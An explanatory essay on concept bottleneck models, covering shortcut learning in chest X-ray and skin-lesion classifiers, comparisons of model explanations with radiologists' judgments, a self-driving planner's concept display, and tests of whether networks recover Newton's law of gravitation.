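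Looking up medical texts made little difference. KnoBo averaged 72.9% across the X-ray tests before and after reversal with questions that GPT-4 wrote from memory, compared with 74.3% with questions from PubMed and 72.0% with questions from textbooks. GPT-4 had probably learned much of the same material in training, so the content of the texts may still matter.

Yang and colleagues also compared randomly chosen concepts with equal numbers of randomly chosen image features. The concepts did better both before and after the reversal, so the benefit does not come only from giving the label predictor fewer inputs. But these experiments do not show whether KnoBo's penalty works because its signs are medically correct or because it stops the label predictor from fitting the training data too closely.

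### When the cue reaches the concept scores

KnoBo's X-ray detectors learned from MIMIC-CXR, while the reversed correlations were in X-rays from two other collections, so the tests mostly challenged the label predictor. A developer with only one source of images has to train the detectors on data that contain the cue. In that case, even a sound rule for predicting the label may not protect the model from relying on the cue.

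Suppose a developer trains a detector for cloudy areas in the lungs on 1,000 X-rays. Of the 500 from a portable scanner, 450 show cloudiness, and of the 500 from a fixed scanner, 50 do. A detector that responds only to the type of scanner is right on 450 X-rays from each scanner, or 90% overall. The label predictor then learns to treat cloudiness as evidence of pneumonia, which is medically correct.

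At another clinic, 50 of the 500 portable X-rays show cloudiness, and so do 450 of the 500 fixed ones. The detector is right on 50 portable and 50 fixed X-rays, or 10% of the total. If cloudiness is the only concept the model uses and always means pneumonia, its diagnoses are right 10% of the time too. The sign penalty cannot help, because the weight on cloudiness already has the expected sign. A doctor who reads the weights will find nothing wrong, and if she corrects the cloudiness score, the diagnosis will be right every time. To find the fault before the diagnoses go wrong, a radiologist would have to label cloudiness on X-rays in which the scanner no longer predicts it.

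Real concept detectors are more likely to respond faintly to a cue than to follow it completely, but a label predictor can combine many faint responses. Suppose 150 concept scores vary independently, and each is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher or lower when the X-ray comes from the portable scanner. Any one score identifies the scanner only 54% of the time, but a linear combination of all 150 can identify it 89% of the time, because the shifts add up faster than the random variation does. This requires the label predictor to choose each weight's sign according to the direction of that score's shift. If the signs follow medical meaning instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the combination typically identifies the scanner no better than a single score does. KnoBo's penalty may help in this way, although real concept scores are correlated, so their shifts would add up more slowly.

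Concept scores can also contain information about a cue even when every detector works properly. Older people tend to have more calcium in their arteries, for example, and the heart looks larger on an X-ray of someone lying down. A model can infer age or position from these signs, which may partly explain why KnoBo did poorly when the researchers reversed those two cues.

The concept list can itself include a shortcut cue. Two medical students reviewed 300 of the generated questions for Yang and colleagues and marked some as irrelevant to diagnosis, including whether the lesion was on the arms or legs and whether it was on the face or scalp. In the test that swapped parts of the body, the answers to these questions would be the shortcut. The students also found questions that nobody could answer from a single image, such as whether a lesion had changed in size over time, which a detector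 could predict only by using something other than the change.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, accept that a CBM can resist shortcuts but object that it discards useful signs nobody listed. In their example, a model learned to recognise flare-ups of a chronic lung disease partly from the shape of the windpipe. Doctors asked to list the signs would probably have mentioned overinflated lungs and left out the windpipe.

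Their argument uses a small linear example. The true answer is Y = C + U, where C is a known concept and U is an unlisted one. In the training data, a shortcut S always equals C. An ordinary regression cannot tell C and S apart, and the solution with the smallest weights divides the credit equally between them:

Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5S + U

For a patient with C = 2 and U = 1, the right answer is 3. If S no longer follows C and is 0, the regression gives 2. A CBM that uses only C is unaffected by the shortcut, but it also has no access to U.

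An incomplete concept list can also distort the weight on a known concept. If U averages half of C in the training data, the best CBM learns Ŷ = 1.5C, because the weight on C also includes U's average contribution. In a new population where U averages zero at every value of C, the correct weight would be 1, so the model would overestimate the effect of C. It would fail the third condition, a principle for a rule, even though it detects C perfectly and uses no shortcut.

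Wang and colleagues propose letting the label predictor use unnamed image features as well as known concepts, but penalizing the unnamed features more heavily. If a is the total size of the weights on unnamed features and b is the overall size of the weights on known concepts, training adds a penalty proportional to a + √(a² + b²). Before scaling, a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 2 if it is on an unnamed feature and 1 if it is on a known concept. The model therefore tends to use unnamed features only for information that the concepts cannot supply. A simpler version first fits a CBM and then trains another model to predict the CBM's errors.

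They trained models with these designs on bird photographs with added visual noise. The amount of noise depended on the bird's concepts, so it gave a clue to the species. They then tested the models on photographs without the noise.

| Model | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts plus image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
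| Concepts plus image, with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| CBM plus a model of its errors | 75.6% | 76.0% |

The CBM's accuracy hardly changed when the cue disappeared, which supports the view that a bottleneck can prevent a model from relying on a shortcut. But two models with a bypass did even better, so a bypass doesn't necessarily bring the shortcut back if training restricts how the model uses the bypass. In KnoBo, by contrast, an unrestricted bypass eliminated the benefit of the concepts.

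Wang and colleagues had made the task easier by training the concept predictor on images whose noise was unrelated to the species. When they trained it on images whose noise correlated with the species, their models still outperformed the others except at the strongest correlation, where the concepts themselves depended heavily on the noise.

Using chest X-rays, Wang and colleagues made fluid in the lungs more common among men in the training data, with a correlation of 0.65, then varied the correlation in the test set up to a complete reversal. Every method, including the CBM, lost a lot of accuracy as the correlation reversed. They explain that sex gave information about the diagnosis that the known concepts did not, which violates an assumption of their method. Those concepts were 2,048 internal values of a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, so the experiment is better evidence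 about reusing medical features than about using named concepts.

### Removing a concept and retraining

A developer who cannot predict the shortcuts can look for them in the finished model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) proposes that an expert inspect the concepts and remove the undesirable ones. The developer then retrains the model to match the expert's preferences. The method particularly suits models that discover their own concepts, because those concepts can be irrelevant or spurious. The paper notes that standard CBMs also learn shortcuts, but argues that shortcuts are easier to see in a model that discovers its concepts. In a standard CBM, they may be hidden among the other concepts.

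This is an advantage when the shortcut is a named concept, such as "chest drain", that an expert can delete from the list. She cannot do the same when the shortcut is weak information about the scanner spread across 150 sensible concepts.

Removing a concept also leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose a model for collapsed lungs adds 3 points for a chest drain and 1 point for a visible lung edge, and diagnoses a collapse at 2 points or more. If the expert deletes the drain, no patient can score more than 1, and the model misses every collapsed lung. Retraining can raise the weight on the lung edge, but if the developer uses the same X-rays, it may also raise the weight on "patient lying down", because patients with drains are often in bed. The developer needs information that the original data lack, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs before treatment or an expert's judgment about the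 remaining weights. She would then have to test the retrained model on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and on patients who still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded.

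## Comparisons with specialists

Researchers can test whether a model reasons like a specialist by comparing the two. They can ask a radiologist whether the model's explanation for a given X-ray sounds right, compare how much weight she and the model give to each sign, or check whether they misdiagnose the same patients. Researchers have mostly asked whether explanations sound right, which is the easiest of these comparisons to make.

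An explanation is plausible if it convinces a specialist, and faithful if it describes what produced the model's answer. Suppose a network diagnoses lung cancer from the lettering in the corner of a chest X-ray. A heat map that highlights the lettering is faithful, but a radiologist would call the lettering irrelevant. A caption that reads "mass in the left lung" would convince her if the X-ray shows a mass, even though the network didn't use the mass to make its diagnosis.

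### One radiologist and 60 X-rays

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents XpertXAI, a CBM that classifies chest X-rays as healthy or as showing one of five kinds of disease. A radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the signs to look for, which became 17 concepts such as "mass", "nodule" and "enlarged heart". Software then labelled the concepts by searching the radiologists' reports in MIMIC-CXR for matching phrases, ignoring negated ones. The researchers trained the concept predictor and the label predictor independently. The label predictor is a decision tree that receives only the concept scores, so XpertXAI has a real bottleneck.

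A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored explanations for 40 cancerous and 20 healthy X-rays, from 0 for clinically irrelevant to 3 for fully relevant. Each XpertXAI explanation consisted of the model's two highest-scoring concepts. These explanations received the top score on all the healthy X-rays and most of the cancerous ones, and the radiologist's only criticism was that the model sometimes confused masses with nodules. Three kinds of heat map, drawn for an ordinary network, mostly scored 0. Explanations from a model that finds its own concepts in radiology reports scored well on the cancerous X-rays but often listed signs that healthy patients did not have.

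The radiologist clearly found XpertXAI's explanations the most plausible, but the scores are weak evidence of which explanations were faithful. The heat maps often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. A map like this could score 0 because it misrepresented the network or because the network used those areas. The three methods also identified largely different pixels as important to the same network, so they cannot all have been right.

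Some of the concepts also make it easy to score well because they just repeat the diagnosis. The only concept for a healthy X-ray is "unremarkable", which radiologists write when they find nothing wrong, and the only one for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what cardiomegaly means. Cancer has five concepts, but a program that displayed "mass" and "nodule" whenever it classified an X-ray as cancer, regardless of how it did so, might also score well.

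Training explains much of the agreement too. A radiologist chose XpertXAI's vocabulary, other radiologists wrote the reports that supplied its labels, and a radiologist judged the result. A model that has learned to reproduce radiologists' descriptions should sound like a radiologist. These scores do not measure whether it recognises a mass from the mass itself, which the earlier tests address by hiding or altering part of the image.

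Rafferty and colleagues also report that XpertXAI diagnosed more accurately than the ordinary network, with an F1 score of 0.866 against 0.740. The comparison is hard to interpret because the ordinary network's F1 score is higher than both its precision (the share of its positive calls that were right), which was 0.555, and its recall (the share of true cases it found), which was 0.731. An F1 score combines the two and cannot exceed both if all three are averaged in the same way.

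Tests of CXR-LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about chest X-rays, show how easily a system can produce plausible text without evidence. When asked whether any features of a healthy X-ray indicated lung cancer, the model usually answered correctly that it found none, but when asked which features indicated lung cancer, it often described disease that was not there.

### Relevant concepts, wrong diagnosis

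*CLEAR* (2026), by Tianyu Han and colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, describes a much larger model, trained on about 870,000 pairs of chest X-rays and reports. A language model first splits the reports into 368,294 short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly". An image network scores how well each X-ray matches each observation. CLEAR then combines these scores using a vector that another language model assigns to each observation, and applies learned weights to produce a score for each diagnosis.

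It is debatable whether this counts as a bottleneck. Every diagnosis passes through the observation scores, but there are more scores than pixels in a 512 by 512 X-ray. The later steps also seem to be weighted sums, as in the models that Tapli and colleagues rebuilt with random words, so the meaning of the observations may do little to limit what the classifier can use. Han and colleagues also built a more conventional CBM from some of the observations.

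Three radiologists with 9, 10 and 15 years' experience checked the ten most important observations for each of 13 findings, or 130 pairs of observation and finding. They rated each observation as relevant to the diagnosis, real but not specific to it, or an artefact such as a position marker or a hospital's habits. The table shows some of their ratings from *CLEAR*'s published reviews alongside the AUC of the same kind of classifier on 500 patients. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

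| Finding | Relevant | Real but not specific | Artefact | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.839 |
| Fracture | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.720 |
| Lung lesion | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0.886 |
| Other pleural disease | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0.908 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.727 |
| Average of all 13 | 89.8% | 10.2% | 0% | 0.870 |

The radiologists agreed well with each other, and they did not know how the model had ranked the observations. But relevance did not consistently go with accuracy. All ten observations for fractures were relevant, yet fractures had the lowest AUC of the 13. The radiologists rated phrases, so a phrase such as "chronic rib fracture" could get the top rating even if the model found it in the wrong patients.

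Han and colleagues found what they call a spurious shortcut when they analysed CLEAR's top observations for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. Most of these observations described atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, which often occurred with enlarged cardiomediastinum in the training data. This contradicts their claim that the absence of artefacts confirms that CLEAR relies on meaningful reasoning "rather than shortcuts". The radiologists rated most of these observations as real but not specific, because atelectasis is a genuine finding. The rating form counted only things like markers and devices as shortcuts, so the radiologists could not record a genuine medical finding as one.

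The problem did show in the ratings, though, since this was the only finding for which the radiologists thought most of the observations were not specific. A specialist who reads the weights can notice that a model overweights a sign. This comes closer to comparing how she and the model weigh evidence than XpertXAI's scores do.

### Correcting the weights

When Han and colleagues submitted the paper, one referee called CLEAR's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable". The referee also objected to the claim that every prediction was "traceable to specific radiological observations", because the scores measure statistical similarity and do not show that a finding is present in the image. Radiologists would still have to judge whether a concept reflected a valid finding or an artefact of the data.

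Han and colleagues conceded the point about traceability. They now say that each prediction can be broken down into weighted contributions from observations, and acknowledge that the link between image and observation is a correlation. A user can still see which observations counted most in the calculation, but not whether the score for "widened mediastinum" came from the mediastinum.

To show that the explanations were useful, the researchers removed every observation that did not concern the mediastinum and refitted the classifier on the remaining 49,167. The AUC for an enlarged cardiomediastinum rose from 0.727 to 0.784. Choosing which observations to remove took the kind of knowledge a specialist has, and a network without named features has no comparable list to edit.

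But the correction recovered only part of the loss. CheXzero, an earlier model without such a list, had an AUC of 0.896 on the same finding before anyone fitted a classifier to the training labels, and 0.728 afterwards. Han and colleagues also point out that the corrected model's top observations all concern the mediastinum, but this was to be expected because the researchers had deleted the rest. The classifier could in principle still reconstruct information about atelectasis from the many scores that remained.

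One referee accepted the revised paper's methods and considered the remaining limitations inherent in the design. The other had rated the method a strong advance from the start and asked mainly for technical checks, such as whether any patients appeared in both the training and test data.

The supplement to *CLEAR* lists 47 observations selected for the conventional concept bottleneck model. About 30 of them describe a sign as getting better or worse, such as "Left lower lung atelectasis has worsened". Radiologists write this after comparing two films, but a model that scores a single film can only infer the change indirectly, perhaps from how ill the patient looks overall. Some of KnoBo's questions have the same problem.

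Another entry on the list is "Right apical pneumothorax reduced with chest tube in place". A radiologist would accept this concept as relevant to a collapsed lung, but it includes the chest tube, a familiar shortcut for models.

To check that the language model had extracted the observations correctly, three radiologists compared 50 of them with the original reports and found none that the model had made up. This shows that the observations are faithful to the reports, but the reports contain comparisons that the image does not.

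### What a list of signs leaves out

XpertXAI and CLEAR are based on the assumption that a good enough list of signs captures what specialists use. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* disputes this for breast cancer. Radiologists grade their suspicion on a scale called BI-RADS, and the paper argues that the grade can reflect intuition about subtle cues even when each separate feature looks benign. A list of concepts also records which signs are present but leaves out how they relate and any clinical guidance on the combination.

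The psychological evidence on dermatologists and radiologists supports the first part of this argument, since both seem to use overall impressions that a list of signs doesn't contain. The paper's remedy is a model called MedCBR, which adds guidelines. During training, a language model that accepts images writes a report on each scan, using the scan, its correct concepts, its diagnosis and the guideline. MedCBR learns to match scans to these reports while also predicting the concepts and the diagnosis.

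MedCBR predicts the concepts and the diagnosis from the same image features, without a concept bottleneck, so correcting a concept would not change the diagnosis. But the language model that writes the explanation would receive the corrected concept, and might justify the same diagnosis differently.

The paper's own comparisons help to separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of removing the bottleneck. The figures are AUCs in percent for the scans and accuracy for the CUB birds, for which the guideline was a condensed field guide:

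| Version | Breast ultrasound | Mammograms | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bottleneck | 91.8 | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| With a bottleneck and guideline text | 92.0 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Without a bottleneck | 93.6 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| Without a bottleneck, with guideline text (MedCBR) | 94.2 | 84.0 | 86.1 |

Removing the bottleneck improved every result more than adding the guideline did, although the differences on the scans are small. This fits the paper's argument that the concepts leave something out. But a guideline is another set of explicit rules, and anything corresponding to a radiologist's intuition more likely reaches the diagnosis directly from the image. Nobody can read what the model takes from the image this way, and it could equally be a shortcut.

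A radiologist designed the rubric for assessing MedCBR's explanations. The rubric measures whether the explanations are coherent and clinically valid, but not whether they describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

### Comparing weights and mistakes

Asking specialists to diagnose cases would be more informative than asking them to rate explanations. A researcher could give radiologists lists of signs without the images, vary one sign at a time, and record how their estimates of the probability of cancer change. If adding an irregular hilum raises a radiologist's estimate from 20% to 60% but the model's from 20% to 25%, the two weigh that sign differently. KnoBo's training rewards weights that point in the medically expected direction, but GPT-4 supplied those directions, and they don't indicate how large the weights should be relative to each other.

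Mistakes can show a resemblance that accuracy hides. Suppose a radiologist and a model each misdiagnose 10 of the same 100 patients. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about one. If they share six, something links them. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

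They are both right about 86 patients and both wrong about 6, so they agree on 92%. Because each is right 90% of the time, chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same patients.

Even if the CBM and a radiologist made the same mistakes, that would not prove that they reason alike. The six films might be blurred, in which case an ordinary network would get them wrong too. A fair test would include such a network, trained on the same images, and a second radiologist to show how similar two specialists' mistakes usually are. Any similarity could be attributed to the concepts only if the CBM's mistakes were closer to the radiologists' than the ordinary network's were.

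The training labels can also lead models to make the same mistakes as radiologists. If the radiologists who wrote the reports often overlooked nodules behind the heart, software that takes its labels from those reports would mark the films as free of nodules, and any network trained on them would learn to overlook the nodules too. The comparison therefore needs a diagnosis from an independent source, such as a biopsy. The radiologists' scores for XpertXAI and ratings for CLEAR cannot be used to test for shared mistakes, because they are judgments of explanations and phrases and do not include the radiologists' own diagnoses.

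### Whether concepts help people decide

A model could be useful even if it does not reason like an expert, provided people can spot its errors. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 non-specialists recruited online. In one study, 363 of them judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species.

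Both models were true CBMs with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Each participant classified ten items with no help, with only the model's answer, with the answer and its concepts, or with the answer and concepts that they could change. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten.

People judged 76% of the emails correctly without help and 81% when they saw only the model's answer. Showing them the concepts as well raised accuracy to 83%, whether or not they could change the concepts, but this improvement over the answer alone was not statistically significant. The concepts seemed to help mainly when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who could read but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was barely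 significant (p = 0.047).

Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs can help people more than an answer alone, but only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively change them. The last condition makes the evidence harder to interpret, because people who choose to change concepts may also be more careful in general.

This is evidence that concepts can help a person correct a model, not that the model reasons well. Participants noticed wrongly detected concepts because they could check them against the email or photograph. A doctor can check "enlarged heart" in the same way, but would find it much harder to catch an error in a concept that she cannot confirm from the image.

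Bogani and colleagues also suggest that inaccurate concepts may lower people's trust in a model. If so, trust depends partly on whether the concepts look right. A doctor could then keep trusting a model like MedCBR, which can list correct concepts without basing its diagnosis on them, even when the diagnosis came from a shortcut. The risk is smaller with XpertXAI because its diagnosis does depend on its concept scores, but those scores may not depend on the right evidence.

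### The car and the cyclist

A trial on a self-driving car tested whether explanations helped people predict what the car would do. Explanations that merely sound right are less likely to pass this test, because a false account of a system should be of little help in predicting its behaviour in new situations.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional inserted a concept classifier called CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner, the neural network that decides where the car should go. CW-Net detects concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use them to choose a path. The researchers trained it on 130 million driving scenes to imitate the original planner's decisions.

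On a test track, a car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner had recognised the cyclist. The concepts on the display indicated that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system intervened. The driver then became more cautious around the cyclist.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives a slightly different account. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer who helped lead the research, writes that the car as a whole detected the cyclist but that the planner was not basing its decisions on this. The display made the driver suspicious, and later analysis identified the backup braking system as the cause. CW-Net is part of the planner, so it could not show why a separate system braked. The useful clue was that a concept that should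 have affected the planner's decision did not.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. That explanation was plausible but false, because the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, which sounds absurd but was apparently correct.

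No competent driver would stop for an imaginary vehicle or rely on emergency brakes to avoid a cyclist. The explanations were useful because they exposed reasons unlike an expert's. A driving instructor might have given them the lowest score in a plausibility study like the one with 60 X-rays. A developer who selected explanations that resemble expert reasoning could therefore discard the ones that reveal a fault.

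MIT News also reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved non-experts' predictions of the car's behaviour in larger online studies, which used simulations of real situations from Las Vegas. To predict what the car would do, participants needed an accurate account of the planner, whether or not it drove well.

The developers call CW-Net "causally faithful" because the planner has to act on its concepts. The design supports this claim but does not fully establish it, for the same reason that a CBM's design does not rule out leakage. The planner needs distances and speeds to choose a path, and a label such as "close to cyclist" does not supply them. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving ability was within 1% of that of leading algorithms, so the final stage must get those details somehow, perhaps from the finer digits of the concept scores. The display could then show a concept that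 did influence the car's path but omit other information that helped determine it.

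## Tests for a general law rather than a good fit

In most of the tests so far, a model does the task it trained for, sometimes on unfamiliar images. Someone who knows a general law can also use it for tasks she has never practised. An astronomer who knows the law of gravitation can predict where Mars will be next year and also work out the pull on a new satellite. Researchers have tried to test whether models can apply what they learned to new tasks like this, though mostly with models that have no concept bottleneck.

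### Animals known only by description

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling ran an early test of this kind, before CBMs existed, in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (2009). They set out to recognise animals that appeared in none of the training photographs. In the method, as outlined in *Visual Transfer Learning* (2012), an overview of the field, people list the attributes of each kind of animal, and researchers train a classifier for each attribute. The system then identifies a new animal only by comparing its photograph with the descriptions.

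Suppose classifiers for "striped", "hooves" and "lives in water" learn from photographs of tigers, horses and whales, then give a new photograph probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A zebra has stripes and hooves and lives on land. If the attributes are independent, the probability that the photograph fits this description is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. A dolphin differs on all three attributes, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.002. The system therefore labels the photograph "zebra", although it had no zebras in its training data.

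Al-Halah and Stiefelhagen (2016), in *How to Transfer?*, called attribute transfer very successful but objected that the usual method ignores how the classes are related. The same attribute can look different across groups of animals, as a zebra's stripes differ from a tiger's. Their method added broader levels of attributes and did significantly better on three datasets, including CUB.

Testing a model on classes absent from its training data is a good way to check grounding. A bird model that infers wing colour from the heads of familiar species will struggle with a species whose head it has never seen. But success on this test is little evidence that a model can learn a principle, because a person supplies the rule that links the attributes to the new class.

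New combinations of familiar concepts are a similar challenge. CBMs did badly on the missing digit pairs and on the blue jay with a yellow crown, and image networks in general have this problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests networks on combinations left out of training, for example by training them on six of the nine combinations of three shapes and three colours. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the familiar combinations and fell by 60% to 80% on the others. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of combinations helped, as it did in the playing-card experiment.

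The network's design also matters. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models on such tasks in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They report that their design, which discourages the representation of one attribute from depending on the others, was 23.43% more accurate than the baselines. It needed 16% more parameters, whereas separating the attributes completely needed 600% more.

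### Predicting orbits without Newton

A test for a general law is easiest to judge when researchers know the law. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies grows with their masses, m₁ and m₂, and falls with the square of the distance r between them. G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

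Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position from the earlier ones. The transformer had 109 million parameters and no concept layer.

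The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples usually fit many rules. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules and not others. Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to test this tendency. They fine-tune copies of a model on many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system, then examine each copy's answers for other inputs.

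One of their simpler examples is a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each position and fine-tune the model on a few sequences, each with the label of its final position. A model that tracks the position should give both sequences the same answer.

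The probe has two scores. Let φ(x) be the true state after sequence x, and let m(x) be the fine-tuned model's answer. Before rescaling, the scores are

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

averaged over many datasets and pairs of sequences. A model that always answers 0 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second, so both are necessary. After rescaling, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

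A transformer trained on the marker's moves always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. On the board game Othello, 99.9% of predicted moves were legal, and the corresponding scores were 0.70 and 0.62. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to treat different Othello boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves, so the models had often learned only as much about the board as their training task required.

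A model that scores poorly on the probe can still transfer what it learned to a new task. When the researchers fine-tuned the Othello transformer to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, it was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier training.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples. In each dataset, the answer was a different simple function of the state. They compared the transformer's answers with those of an "oracle", a model that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

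### Five samples, five laws

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer could predict force. They first fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied.

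The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), did not contain distance. When the oracle made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

A formula search returns a formula even when no simple law fits, so the network may not compute anything like cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). The better evidence against a general law is that the network's formulas differed from each other, while the search found the correct formula from the oracle's forces.

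The test is also made harder because a planet's own mass cancels out of its motion. A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit around a much heavier star, though the forces on them differ. To partly address this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough in principle to work out the planet's mass. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again failed to recover the law.

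### Choosing between Kepler and Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make distances, and so forces, hard to compute.

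They trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Then they used linear probes to find out how well its internal values encoded the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse. The figures are values of R²:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
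|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, but given only two positions, it encodes the gravitational force. The long-history version also predicted more accurately over long periods, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the less Newtonian version.

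The result for two positions is less impressive than it seems. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, a is the acceleration and t is the time between steps, the next position is approximately 2r₂ − r₁ + a·t². Any network that predicts it accurately has to compute something close to the acceleration, so a probe is likely to find it. All the orbits also had the same central mass, so the network couldn't learn how force depends on the star's mass. And a probe only shows that information is present, while the force test requires the network to use it for a new task.

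### What it took to recover the law

A different kind of network, called a graph network, did lead researchers to Newton's formula. It represents each body as a point and each possible interaction as a line between two points. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained one on 30 years of NASA data on the motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all.

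For each pair of bodies, part of the network turns the distance and direction between them into a vector that serves as a force. The network adds up the vectors for each body and divides the sum by a learned number that serves as the body's mass. The result is the predicted acceleration, the only quantity that training compares with the data. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of this work, pointed out that the parts of such a network correspond to forces and their sum.

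The researchers then ran a formula search on the part of the network that computes the forces. Of more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers put the formula into the network and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

Much of Newton's physics was there from the start:

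| Supplied by the researchers | Found from the data |
|---|---|
| Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up | How the force depends on distance |
| The two forces in a pair are equal and opposite | How the force depends on the masses |
| Acceleration is force divided by mass | The masses, relative to the Sun's |
| Position and orientation in space make no difference | The value of the constant |
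| Simple formulas are preferable | |

Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions, particularly Newton's second and third laws and the symmetry of space. These assumptions left the network with one unknown function to learn.

Even so, the network itself learned only a good fit. Its predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2%, but its orbits drifted from the real ones after several months. The formula stayed accurate for longer, and Lemos and colleagues expect it to work at any scale, whereas the network is reliable only on data like its training data. The preference for simple formulas was therefore essential to finding a general law, but it was not enough on its own, since Vafa and colleagues used the same search software on their transformer and got nonsense.

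This network is nearly the reverse of a CBM, in which labels fix what each internal number should mean and the model learns how to combine the numbers. Here, the researchers fixed how the numbers combine, and the network had to find the forces and masses without labels. As with the neuro-symbolic models discussed earlier, a fixed rule can leave the concepts ambiguous. Doubling every force and every mass gives the same accelerations, so the researchers set the Sun's mass to 1.

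A network can also capture a law using quantities that people would not choose. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a network that finds its own quantities for motion under gravity. These were mixtures of a body's distance and how fast that distance changes, and they described the motion correctly. The network might score poorly on a concept called "distance" even though it had the right dynamics.

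### Language models with a concept layer

The physics experiments used small, specialised networks. Developers have also added concept layers to language models, hoping this will let people follow and control what the model writes.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built models that classify text and models that generate it. For the classifier, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A second model scores how similar each text is to each concept, and a language model learns to reproduce those scores. A final layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of the concept scores.

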